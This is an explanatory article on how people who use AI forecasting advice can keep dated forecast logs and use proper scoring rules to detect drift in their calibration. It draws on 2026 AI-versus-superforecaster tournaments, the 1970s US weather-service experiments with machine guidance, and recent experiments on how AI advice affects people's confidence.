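# Tracking whether people who use AI advice stay calibrated: forecast logs and proper scoring

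## What does it mean to stay calibrated when an AI gives advice?

A probability forecast is a number for how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a borrower defaults within two years. Weather forecasters publish these numbers every day, and doctors, credit officers and purchasing managers act on them too, often without writing them down. A single forecast of 70% can't turn out right or wrong, since it is compatible with both rain and no rain, but a long run of forecasts can. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days to which she gives 20%, and so on.

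People who make these judgments for a living increasingly see an AI's answer before they settle on their own. Their confidence could slowly stop matching how often they are right, probably without their noticing. To detect the change, they need a prospective log, a dated record of forecasts made before anyone knows the outcomes. The log must include criteria for deciding what happened, and it must not be edited later.

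Crowds, at least, can be well calibrated. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about one million questions from the prediction platforms Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which found that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. When the study broke the data into finer slices, it also found systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas, so forecasts that are well calibrated overall may still be poorly calibrated on the questions someone cares about most.

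### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from her because the town's rainfall records give the same number. A second forecaster says 10% on two thirds of days and 70% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is also calibrated, but a builder can use his forecasts to decide whether to pour concrete. Unlike hers, his forecasts have resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

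The usual way to get both qualities into one number comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked, and one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness. The Brier score, in the form now common, counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, takes the squared difference between that and the stated probability, and averages over all forecasts:

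Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score is also proper, which roughly means that people do best by reporting what they believe.

The first forecaster scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each wet day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry day. Since 30% of days are wet, her average is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The second forecaster averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on his 10% days and 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on his 70% days. Two thirds of his days are 10% days and one third are 70% days, so his overall average is 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.21 = 0.13.

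The difference of 0.08 is his resolution. It equals the average squared distance between the frequency of rain in each of his two groups and the overall 30%, which is ⅔ × 0.2² + ⅓ × 0.4². In general, the Brier score is the uncertainty of the events (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution. The penalty is zero for both forecasters.

A third forecaster might say 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. He separates the days perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. His Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the score of the woman who always says 30%. A person's score can therefore improve while their calibration gets worse, so detecting lost calibration requires measuring it separately from the score.

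### The first forecast, the AI forecast and the final forecast

When a person forecasts an event with advice from an AI, there are three probabilities. The first forecast is the one the person records before seeing the AI's answer. The AI forecast is the probability the AI gives. The final forecast is the one the person records after seeing the AI's answer and bases the decision on. Most workplaces would keep only the final forecast, if they kept any.

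Suppose a factory buyer forecasts whether orders will arrive late. Each year she places 100 orders with a group of troubled suppliers, and 70 arrive late. Here are three ways her forecasts for that group might look.

| | First forecast | AI forecast | Final forecast | Share that arrived late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two years on, first version | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
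| Two years on, second version | 70% | 70% | 85% | 70% |

In the first version, she no longer examines the orders closely because the AI will give her a forecast anyway, and her own guess has risen to 90%. She then adopts the AI's forecast. Her final forecasts are as well calibrated as ever and score 0.21. Her first forecasts have worsened to 0.25, but an auditor who saw only the final ones would not notice. The decline matters when the software is down, or when the AI badly misjudges a new supplier and she has no sound view of her own to compare with its forecast.

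The second version is the reverse. Her own judgment is intact, but she treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence and raises her final forecast to 85%. The agreement adds nothing because she and the AI have read the same delivery records, though two forecasters who each say 70% on different evidence may together have grounds for a higher number. Her final forecasts score about 0.23, which is worse than if she had ignored the AI.

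Her first forecasts could also get worse while staying calibrated. If she started forecasting the factory's overall rate of late deliveries for every order, like the woman who always says 30%, she would still be calibrated, but her forecasts would have no resolution.

Drift is a gradual change in a person's calibration over months or years, and a single test of calibration can't detect it. Suppose the buyer gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events in each of two years. In the first year 80 of them happen, so she was too cautious. In the second year only 60 happen, so she has become overconfident. A single test over both years finds that 140 of 200 happened, exactly 70%, and she appears perfectly calibrated. A test of the second year alone would show the overconfidence, but not whether it was new. Detecting drift requires dated forecasts from both periods and some allowance for luck, which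 also affects these counts.

### How good the advice is in 2026

Until recently, a skilled forecaster lost little by ignoring an AI's probability. That has changed within about a year, and the best evidence comes from tournaments in which people and AIs forecast the same questions.

Metaculus runs a recurring comparison called FutureEval between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, and the ten best bots, programs that search for news and use language models to produce a probability. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

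Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots scored −0.26 per question in the summer 2026 season, which is about the difference between giving 69.8% and 70% to the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025 they scored −20.03, roughly the difference between 57% and 70%. Their scores in the three seasons before that ranged from −8.9 to −17.7, and their spring 2026 score was −1.25. In the individual rankings, four professionals still beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

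The summer gap of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. That p-value implies a standard error of around three points, so a true lead of five or six points for either side would fit the data. Metaculus gave the same caution about its spring result, which had a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of those questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

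The other main comparison is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and extrapolated parity to November 2026. In July, ahead of that date, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The one-sided p-value against equal accuracy was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The Institute calls the results "more consistent with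 superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. To account for the gap, it adjusts statistically for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the Institute also concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

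Another objection is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and on those both the people and the AI systems saw the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by simply submitting that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast and Cassi's system came closest. Parity between people and AI systems on those questions therefore means they were equally good at improving on a price they had all seen, which left very little room for improvement. The same problem applies to the buyer who sees an AI forecast before making her own. A good score for her final forecasts means little until someone compares it with the score she would have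 got by copying the AI.

The parity also holds for standard questions, of the form "will X happen by date Y?". In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Alexander also reports that experts at the institute still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters. Many of the questions people have at work are conditional, such as "will deliveries improve if we change supplier?", so it would be a mistake to assume the tournament results apply to every question an AI will answer.

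### Two separate worries

The first worry is that people trust good advice too little. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the October standings on ForecastBench's index, where a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and an infallible one gets 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Few credit officers or buyers are superforecasters. If an AI does as well on their questions as on the benchmark's, which would need checking, overruling it out of habit or pride will on average make their forecasts worse. Their logs would then show the AI's forecasts scoring consistently better than their final forecasts.

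The second worry is that people lose the ability to notice bad advice. Harford compares forecasting with writing an essay. Someone who has a language model write it may get an excellent essay but misses the thinking that drafting requires. The advice will sometimes be bad. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he thought they couldn't compete. He also finds them sometimes too confident and apt to miss connections that other forecasters would make. Good Judgment describes an AI system that relied heavily on market prices to forecast US interest rates. Before the September 2025 decision, its probability of a cut wavered below 90% while superforecasters stayed at 100%, and the cut came. One event can't show that 100% was the better-judged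 forecast, but it illustrates a kind of disagreement that people can have only if they've formed their own view.

An independent view doesn't help when people and AI make the same mistake, so a buyer whose first forecast matches the AI's may be wrong in the same way. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize math problems that year, and it did. He counts this among many cases in which both had underestimated AI progress.

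The second worry would appear in a log as worsening first forecasts, or as final forecasts that follow the AI when it was wrong. Someone can have both problems at once, overruling the AI when it is right and following it when it is wrong. Telling people to defer more would address the first problem but could easily make the second worse, since a person who expects to defer has less reason to work out a first forecast.

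## What happened to weather forecasters when machines began to give them probabilities?

Weather forecasters have given probabilities alongside a machine for longer than anyone else. In 1965, after several years of trials, the US National Weather Service began adding a chance of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. By the early 1970s, its forecasters also had a computer's estimate of that chance. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Robert Winkler, of Indiana University's business school, ran some of the first experiments on how forecasters used it. Murphy and Winkler (1973) recall in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* that both forecasters and the public resisted the rain probabilities at first, but within a few years they became an accepted part of the forecast.

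The rain forecasts were easy to score because the service clearly defined rain as at least 0.01 inch falling within a twelve-hour period, normally at the official gauge. Forecasters gave probabilities for several periods on each shift and could check them within a day or two.

Even so, when Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters, they found that many often used definitions other than the official one. Some varied their definition with the type of precipitation, the terrain, or whether they expected a measurable amount or only a trace. A forecaster who counts a trace as rain will tend to give probabilities that are too high for the official gauge. His record will look badly calibrated, partly because he is forecasting a different event.

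### How well calibrated the forecasters were

Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters can give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities for both. An experiment they ran in Denver without machine probabilities had more mixed results.

*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes a study in which four experienced forecasters predicted high and low temperatures between August 1972 and March 1973. Two of them chose temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside those ranges 45% and 73% of the time, so they were well calibrated. The other two had to use ranges 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and estimate the probability that each would contain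 the temperature. Their estimates averaged 60% and 80%, but over 122 forecasts the ranges contained the temperature only 46% and 66% of the time.

The second pair were clearly overconfident. With only two people in each group, the difference could come from the people or from the way they had to answer. It still suggests that good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, even among people who issue probabilities every working day.

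### The experiment at Great Falls and Seattle

Murphy and Winkler's other experiment that winter is an early example of the log the factory buyer would need. Nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, and six at Seattle took part from December 1972 to March 1973. Whenever they were on public forecasting duty, they studied all the available information except the machine's probabilities and wrote down their own estimate of the chance of rain. Then they looked at the machine's figure and wrote down a final estimate. The Great Falls forecasters covered five Montana towns, the Seattle forecasters covered Seattle and Yakima, and each forecaster gave probabilities for three periods ahead. The published counts are 2,646 forecasts for Great Falls and 946 for Seattle.

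Meteorologists call a machine forecast of this kind "guidance." In 1972, the guidance came from a system named PEATMOS. A computer model first simulated the atmosphere, and a statistical procedure then used past cases to convert the model's output into a probability, for example by finding how often rain had fallen when the model predicted 80% relative humidity. Later versions were called Model Output Statistics, or MOS.

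To measure how much the guidance influenced the forecasters, Murphy and Winkler calculated what can be called a shift ratio:

Shift ratio = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

In the weather case, the machine guidance replaces the AI forecast. A forecaster who starts at 40%, sees guidance of 60% and settles on 44% has moved 4 points out of a possible 20, so the shift ratio is 0.2. The ratio is 0 when the forecaster ignores the guidance and 1 when they copy it. It is undefined when the first forecast and the guidance are the same.

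On average, the forecasters moved about a fifth of the way (0.18 at Great Falls and 0.20 at Seattle, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.016).

The average ratio can hide very different habits. Most of the probabilities in use were ten points apart, so a forecaster at 30% who saw guidance of 40% could usually only keep 30%, a ratio of 0, or switch to 40%, a ratio of 1. An average of 0.2 might describe people who move slightly toward the guidance every time, or people who ignore it four times out of five and copy it the fifth. Anyone using the ratio to look for growing dependence on an AI should look at the whole spread of values.

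The forecasters' scores before and after seeing the guidance were almost identical. Murphy and Winkler used two scores, one equivalent to the Brier score and one based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. By both measures, the guidance was slightly better than the forecasters at Great Falls and slightly worse at Seattle. The final forecasts scored a little better than the first ones at Great Falls and a little worse at Seattle, as one would expect if the forecasters moved slightly toward the guidance in both places. Murphy and Winkler warned against firm conclusions about these effects until someone had analysed the individual forecasts.

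It would be easy to read this as proof that the forecasters wasted the guidance, but some arithmetic shows why it isn't. Suppose a forecaster always moves the same share *s* of the way toward the machine. The Brier score of the final forecasts is then

final = (1 − s) × first + s × machine − s(1 − s) × D

where "first" and "machine" are the Brier scores of the first forecasts and the guidance, and D is the average squared gap between the two sets of forecasts. The last term is a bonus for combining two different opinions. If the two are equally accurate, the best possible share is one half.

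The bonus is small when the opinions are close. With a typical gap of 10 percentage points, D is 0.01. Moving a fifth of the way then improves the Brier score by 0.0016, and moving halfway improves it by 0.0025. If the first forecasts scored 0.10, those are improvements of 1.6% and 2.5%. So the forecasters could have used the guidance sensibly and still shown almost no change in their scores. A workplace that finds no gain from AI advice should check how often the advice differed much from what its staff already thought.

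The published counts also allow a rough check of calibration. At Great Falls, measurable precipitation fell in about 12% of cases, but the forecasters' probabilities averaged 19.8% both before and after they saw the guidance, and the guidance averaged 18.4%. When the forecasters' final probability was 60%, precipitation fell only 41% of the time. At Seattle, precipitation fell in about 28% of cases, while the final forecasts averaged 35.1% and the guidance 42.8%. When the guidance for Seattle was 90%, precipitation fell only 54% of the time.

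Both the forecasters and the machine guidance gave rain too high a chance that winter, and seeing the guidance barely corrected the forecasters' average. One winter has a limited number of storms, and a single storm can determine the outcome of many forecasts, so these figures don't establish a lasting bias.

Murphy and Winkler gave two reasons why the guidance might matter more elsewhere. Their forecasters saw it only after they had studied everything else and committed to a number. Guidance seen early might have had more influence, and they wrote in the journal version of their report that the design probably understates the machine's effect. Mountains also strongly affect rainfall in both regions, and PEATMOS did not yet properly account for them, so the forecasters could have had good reasons to trust it less than forecasters on flat land would.

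### Snellman's warning

Four years later, Leonard Snellman, chief of scientific services for the Weather Service's Western Region, was worried that forecasters were trusting the machine too much. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he warned that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He thought that many did so and that the practice, which he called "meteorological cancer", was slowly spreading.

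Snellman thought part of the cause was how managers treated mistakes. When forecasters departed from the guidance, managers usually criticised those who were wrong but seldom praised those who were right. Copying the machine was therefore safer for the forecaster, even when it did not give the best forecast. Senior managers were also discussing whether forecasters should concentrate on the first few hours and leave later periods to the machine. Snellman doubted that people could do this and still perform well in an emergency, and compared it to asking an athlete to produce in pressure games without ever practising.

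His evidence for a decline was thin, as he partly admitted. The quality of forecasts in Chicago had slipped slightly over six years before recovering in the last two. He suggested that the slip might come from forecasters' growing reluctance to disagree with the machine, but added that one would need more information to be confident of this. He also noted that Chicago's forecasts had improved markedly after 1951, when he left the office there. The Chicago figures are percentages of correct temperature and rain forecasts, so they measure accuracy, not calibration.

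The rain probabilities in his own region were more worrying. The service measured them by how much their Brier score improved on climatology, which means always forecasting the local historical frequency. The machine's improvement rose from about 17% in the early 1970s to about 25% in the winter of 1974–75. The region's forecasters had stayed around 25% throughout, so their lead had almost disappeared. This made their jobs harder to defend, since they had the machine's guidance when they made their forecasts and could have matched its score by copying it.

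### The MAN/MOS programme

In December 1975 the region responded with MAN/MOS, a programme covering all nine of its forecast offices. Alexander MacDonald, who worked in Snellman's division and designed the scoring system, describes it in detail. Every week headquarters sent each office its Brier scores beside those of the guidance, and a ranking of the offices by how far they had beaten the machine. Forecasters also received a list of their individual forecasts and errors next to the machine's, so they could see within days where they had gained or lost by disagreeing with it.

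*The MAN/MOS Program* (MacDonald, 1977) gives the percentages by which the forecasters' Brier scores for rain probabilities beat those of the guidance in the first three seasons.

| Season | Forecasts | First 12 hours | 12–24 hours | 24–36 hours | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1975 to March 1976 | 12,833 | 18.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| Late March to early October 1976 | 20,229 | 11.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
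| October 1976 to 30 January 1977 | 12,852 | 12.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 8.4% |

In the first winter, every office beat the machine guidance in every period. Great Falls, where the guidance had been slightly ahead of the forecasters in 1972–73, had the smallest lead of the nine offices, at 7.8%. The region's forecasters improved on climatology by nearly 34%. The guidance stayed near 25%, so a decline in its performance can't explain the forecasters' new lead.

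These are large differences by the standards of the subject, but they are differences in overall score. MacDonald's report doesn't give the frequency of rain at each stated probability, so it can't show whether calibration or resolution improved. (The programme also compared forecasts of low cloud at airports, where the rarity of the event makes scoring harder.)

### Were forecasters copying the machine or straying too far from it?

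Snellman took the results as support for his warning. He thought forecasters had been becoming dependent on the machines, and that management's attention had motivated them to be meteorologists again. MacDonald's analysis of the winter before the programme points to a nearly opposite problem.

He took the region's forecasts from 1974–75 and calculated how they would have scored if headquarters had limited how far forecasters could depart from the machine's probabilities. For example, if the machine's probability was 80% and the forecaster's was 20%, a limit of 50 points meant he scored the forecast as 30%. He repeated the calculation with tighter and tighter limits, where a limit of zero would mean copying the machine.

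The forecasters would have done substantially better if they had moved no more than 20 points from the guidance, because they tended to adjust it in the right direction but too far. The best limit was about 30 points for the first twelve hours, 20 for the next twelve and 10 for the period after that. These limits were chosen after seeing the season's weather, so the improvement is slightly overstated. But it makes sense that the best limit shrinks with time, because seeing the current sky helps a forecaster less with forecasts further ahead.

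Limits on disagreement with the guidance would have made no difference if every forecaster had been copying it. MacDonald concluded that forecasters treated the guidance as one piece of information among many when it deserved more weight. His conclusion fits the small shift ratios at Great Falls and Seattle two winters earlier. His division advised forecasters to start from the machine's probability, depart from it substantially only for very good reasons, and "cozy up" to the guidance when unsure.

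By the same calculation, any limit would have made the forecasts from the programme's first winter worse over all periods together, although a limit would still have helped slightly in the third period. The forecasters' large disagreements with the machine had begun to improve their forecasts. This is better evidence than the headline lead that they had really changed how they used guidance, because it compares their actual forecasts with adjusted versions of the same forecasts. It isn't conclusive, since large disagreements would also have helped more if the machine had made more large errors that winter.

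Snellman and MacDonald could both have been right about different forecasters, or about the same forecaster on different days. Someone might copy the guidance through a quiet week and then overreact to a storm. The final forecasts can't reveal this, and the programme didn't collect forecasts made before people saw the guidance. Its main advice, to start from the machine's number, made those earlier forecasts harder to collect. The advice may well have improved accuracy, but it also removed the means of checking whether people could still forecast without the machine, an ability Snellman feared they were losing.

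### How much of the recovery was due to attention?

The programme had no control group because all nine offices in the region joined. If headquarters had started with four or five offices chosen at random and added the others a year later, it could have compared the two groups over the same winter.

The programme also changed several things at once. Managers began to watch the scores and make offices compete, forecasters got quick feedback, and headquarters taught them about the machine's weaknesses while telling them to give it more weight. Snellman emphasised motivation, but the instructions alone might have produced much of the gain. The truncated forecasts of 1974–75 would have scored better without anyone becoming more motivated or skilled.

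New equipment may also have helped. San Francisco led the table in the first winter, beating the guidance by 22.6% overall and by 35.1% in the first twelve hours. Snellman attributed some of its success to loops of satellite pictures that its forecasters could watch continually. But this can't account for the whole result, because leaving San Francisco out lowers the region's lead only from 11.9% to about 11%.

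Another weakness of the comparison with earlier winters is that the figures for 1975–76 come from 18 stations, while those for earlier years come from a different set that included more stations for some offices. Snellman and MacDonald both considered the two comparable, but rain may have been easier or harder to forecast at the stations that were dropped, and neither recalculated the earlier winters using only the 18. Snellman also had an interest in the result. His division ran the programme, and an editorial note at the front of his paper says the verification data were being used to promote the importance of people in forecasting.

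Cooley, Zbar and colleagues report in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978* that forecasters across the country still beat the guidance on temperature and precipitation, but that their lead generally shrank over the five years. The Western Region's lead grew during that time, so something there probably differed from the rest of the country.

The same summary, however, shows that the national percentage of correct precipitation forecasts rose sharply in 1976 and fell back to its 1975 level in 1977. Whatever caused that rise could also have helped the western forecasters, whose lead was largest in early 1976. The national summary used a different score, so subtracting one series from the other would not give the programme's effect.

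The lead was 8.4% in the second winter, well above the negligible margin of 1974–75 but below the first winter's 11.9%. Some of the initial effect may have come from novelty or from the weather. The two winters were not equally hard to forecast, since the guidance's own Brier score was 0.111 in the first and 0.066 in the second. The programme probably helped, but it remains unknown how much of the help came from renewed effort and how much from better instructions about the machine.

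### The human lead since the 1970s

Murphy and others later found that US guidance had improved at least as much as the forecasters' own forecasts. They discussed how guidance enters a forecaster's judgment and stressed the need for controlled experiments on how people combine information from different sources. Routine verification could not show how forecasters used the guidance, because it scored the two sets of forecasts separately. To learn what a forecaster adds, one needs to know how often it rained when, say, the guidance was 30% and the forecaster said 50%. With twelve possible probabilities for each, a table of every combination has 144 cells, and many of them will be nearly empty.

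In the second half of 2003, averaging the statistical guidance from four different models produced temperature and precipitation forecasts that matched or beat those of the Weather Service's human forecasters at nearly all of the 30 US locations tested. Averaging forecasts improves accuracy by an amount that depends on how much they differ. A forecaster who moves toward the guidance can benefit from this effect, but so can an average of four models with different errors, with no person involved.

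Human forecasters still did better than machines on some tasks. For at least two decades up to the early 2010s, forecasters at the national Weather Prediction Center improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40% when predicting where an inch or more of precipitation would fall within a day. They improved on the leading European model by 5% to 15%. These comparisons used raw model output, which is easier to beat than statistically corrected guidance. But the same forecasters also beat corrected guidance from one of the American models on maximum temperatures several days ahead, and their lead had been growing over the previous five years. These results show the forecasters' accuracy but can't be used to measure their calibration, because the forecasts gave an amount of rain or a temperature without a probability.

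Whether forecasters gave better rain probabilities than machine guidance depended on which weather model the guidance used. *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) covers the service's official forecasts, which forecasters in local offices make and which are now kept in a national digital database. Between September 2012 and September 2014, the official rain probabilities had better Brier scores than guidance based on the American global model, but worse scores than guidance based on the European model. Forecasters had the American-based guidance but did not yet have the European-based guidance, so they had not ignored better advice. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether they would have improved on the European-based guidance, copied it or made it worse.

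In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model daily alongside its conventional one. Comparisons between new and old models measure how good the advice has become, but not how forecasters use it. The long record contains decades of guidance and final forecasts, enough to track forecasters' lead over successive machines. But apart from experiments such as the one at Great Falls and Seattle, it lacks forecasts that people made before seeing the guidance, so it can't show whether forecasters who spent their careers with guidance became worse at judging the weather without it.

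## What does AI advice do to people's confidence and accuracy?

Unlike the weather records, experiments can show how people answer without AI advice, because a researcher can ask for an answer before showing the advice or withhold it altogether. Most recent experiments test members of the public on questions with known answers, such as logic puzzles, so the results may not apply to experienced people forecasting real events.

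AI advice made people better calibrated in some experiments and worse in others, and people followed it too often in some and too rarely in others. These results seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Some asked how confident people were in their own answers, some asked how well people could tell when the AI was right, and some recorded only whether people followed its advice. The factory buyer, for example, might know exactly how reliable her AI is and still overrate her own guesses.

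### Confidence in one's own answers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the log the buyer would need, in *As Confidence Aligns*. They asked 270 Americans to guess whether various people earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and education. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 51% to 100%. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

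During the middle stage, participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, even though they gave their own answer and confidence before the AI's answer appeared. The gap between a person's average confidence and 80.4% shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, and in the last stage, without the AI, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Accuracy didn't change. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them, or decided by itself while they watched.

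People took on the AI's confidence but not its accuracy. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and 72% confident. If watching an AI that is usually about 80% sure raises her confidence to 76%, her overconfidence grows from 8 points to 12. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and moving towards it helped them. A less confident AI might have improved most people's calibration, but only by luck, since they would still have been copying its confidence.

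This is a problem for anyone keeping a log. The first forecast is supposed to show what a person thinks without the AI. Recording it before she sees today's AI answer keeps that answer from influencing her view of the case, but earlier answers may already have changed her general level of confidence.

The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so the shift toward the AI's confidence could have another cause. People who happen to start with very high or very low confidence often give less extreme numbers later, whatever they see in between. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who began above the AI came down while others rose, which rules out a general boost to confidence but not this effect. The effect does not easily explain why feedback made a difference, though. Confidence in the last stage was significantly closer to the AI's than at the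 start among participants who got no feedback, but not among the half who learned after every question whether they had been right.

A similar experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 159 people the same kind of income question. After 20 practice questions, participants learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, but this feedback alone did not improve their later answers. They then answered 20 more, some alone and some with an AI. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion were better calibrated than those who worked alone. Cau and Spano attribute this to people adopting both the AI's answers and its confidence without weighing the advice critically.

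The two results probably differ because they concern different answers. Li and colleagues measured calibration on people's first answers, while the improvement that Cau and Spano describe depends on people changing their answers to match the AI's. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who adopts its answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated, but she isn't if she adopts that confidence and keeps her own answers. Both effects could occur in the same person, making her final forecasts look better while her first forecasts got worse.

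People can also become better calibrated and still be badly overconfident. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on hard biology questions with either language models or ordinary internet search. Those with language models were more confident and better calibrated. When they said they were 100% sure, their answers scored about 0.45 on average, against roughly 0.35 for the others. A calibrated person who says 100% should be right every time, so both groups were far off. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, so a few people's habits may have strongly affected the calibration curves.

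Other researchers ask people to estimate their score once, at the end. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately.

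Weak performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves more than strong ones do, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that this is because AI can make anyone's work look expert, which removes a clue people normally use to judge their own ability. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly. People often overestimate their scores on hard tests even without AI, so the four-point error can't all be attributed to AI.

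In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people in five groups, participants underestimated their scores on a six-point test. Those who had worked without AI scored 0.93 points higher than they had predicted, and those who had worked with an ordinary AI assistant scored 0.53 points higher. The five groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.22). That isn't strong evidence of no effect, because the 0.40-point difference between these two groups is about twice its standard error. But it would be wrong to call that difference significant if the pair was chosen after seeing the results.

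The same experiment also measured how often a person reported more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, which is closer to resolution. The figure was 75% without AI and 70% with the ordinary assistant, again with no significant difference between groups.

### Telling when the AI is right

People can learn to correct for an AI's miscalibration if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 rounds of a judgment task. In each round, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each round, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

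Every participant saw an AI that was right half the time, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. When the AI's confidence was a reliable guide to its accuracy, participants judged correctly in 62% of the first ten rounds and 86% of the last ten. With an overconfident AI they improved from 55% to 87%, and with an underconfident one from 62% to 88%. Participants did worst with the fourth AI, which was more likely to be right when it expressed less confidence. They improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them did not exceed 60% in the last 20 rounds.

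Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula. If the AI states confidence *c* and the person thinks it has a chance *v* of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give its stated confidence. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and *v*. People trusted the AI at first, and when it gave 50%, they thought it had about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, their estimates closely followed the AI's true accuracy in every condition except the reversed one. The people who failed in that condition ended with *w* near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not that higher confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

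This is encouraging for anyone whose AI is consistently overconfident, but the conditions were very easy. Feedback came within seconds, and the AI's confidence differed so clearly between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have correctly classified 97% of them as right or wrong. A credit officer who waits two years to see whether a borrower defaults will learn much more slowly, and from a weaker signal.

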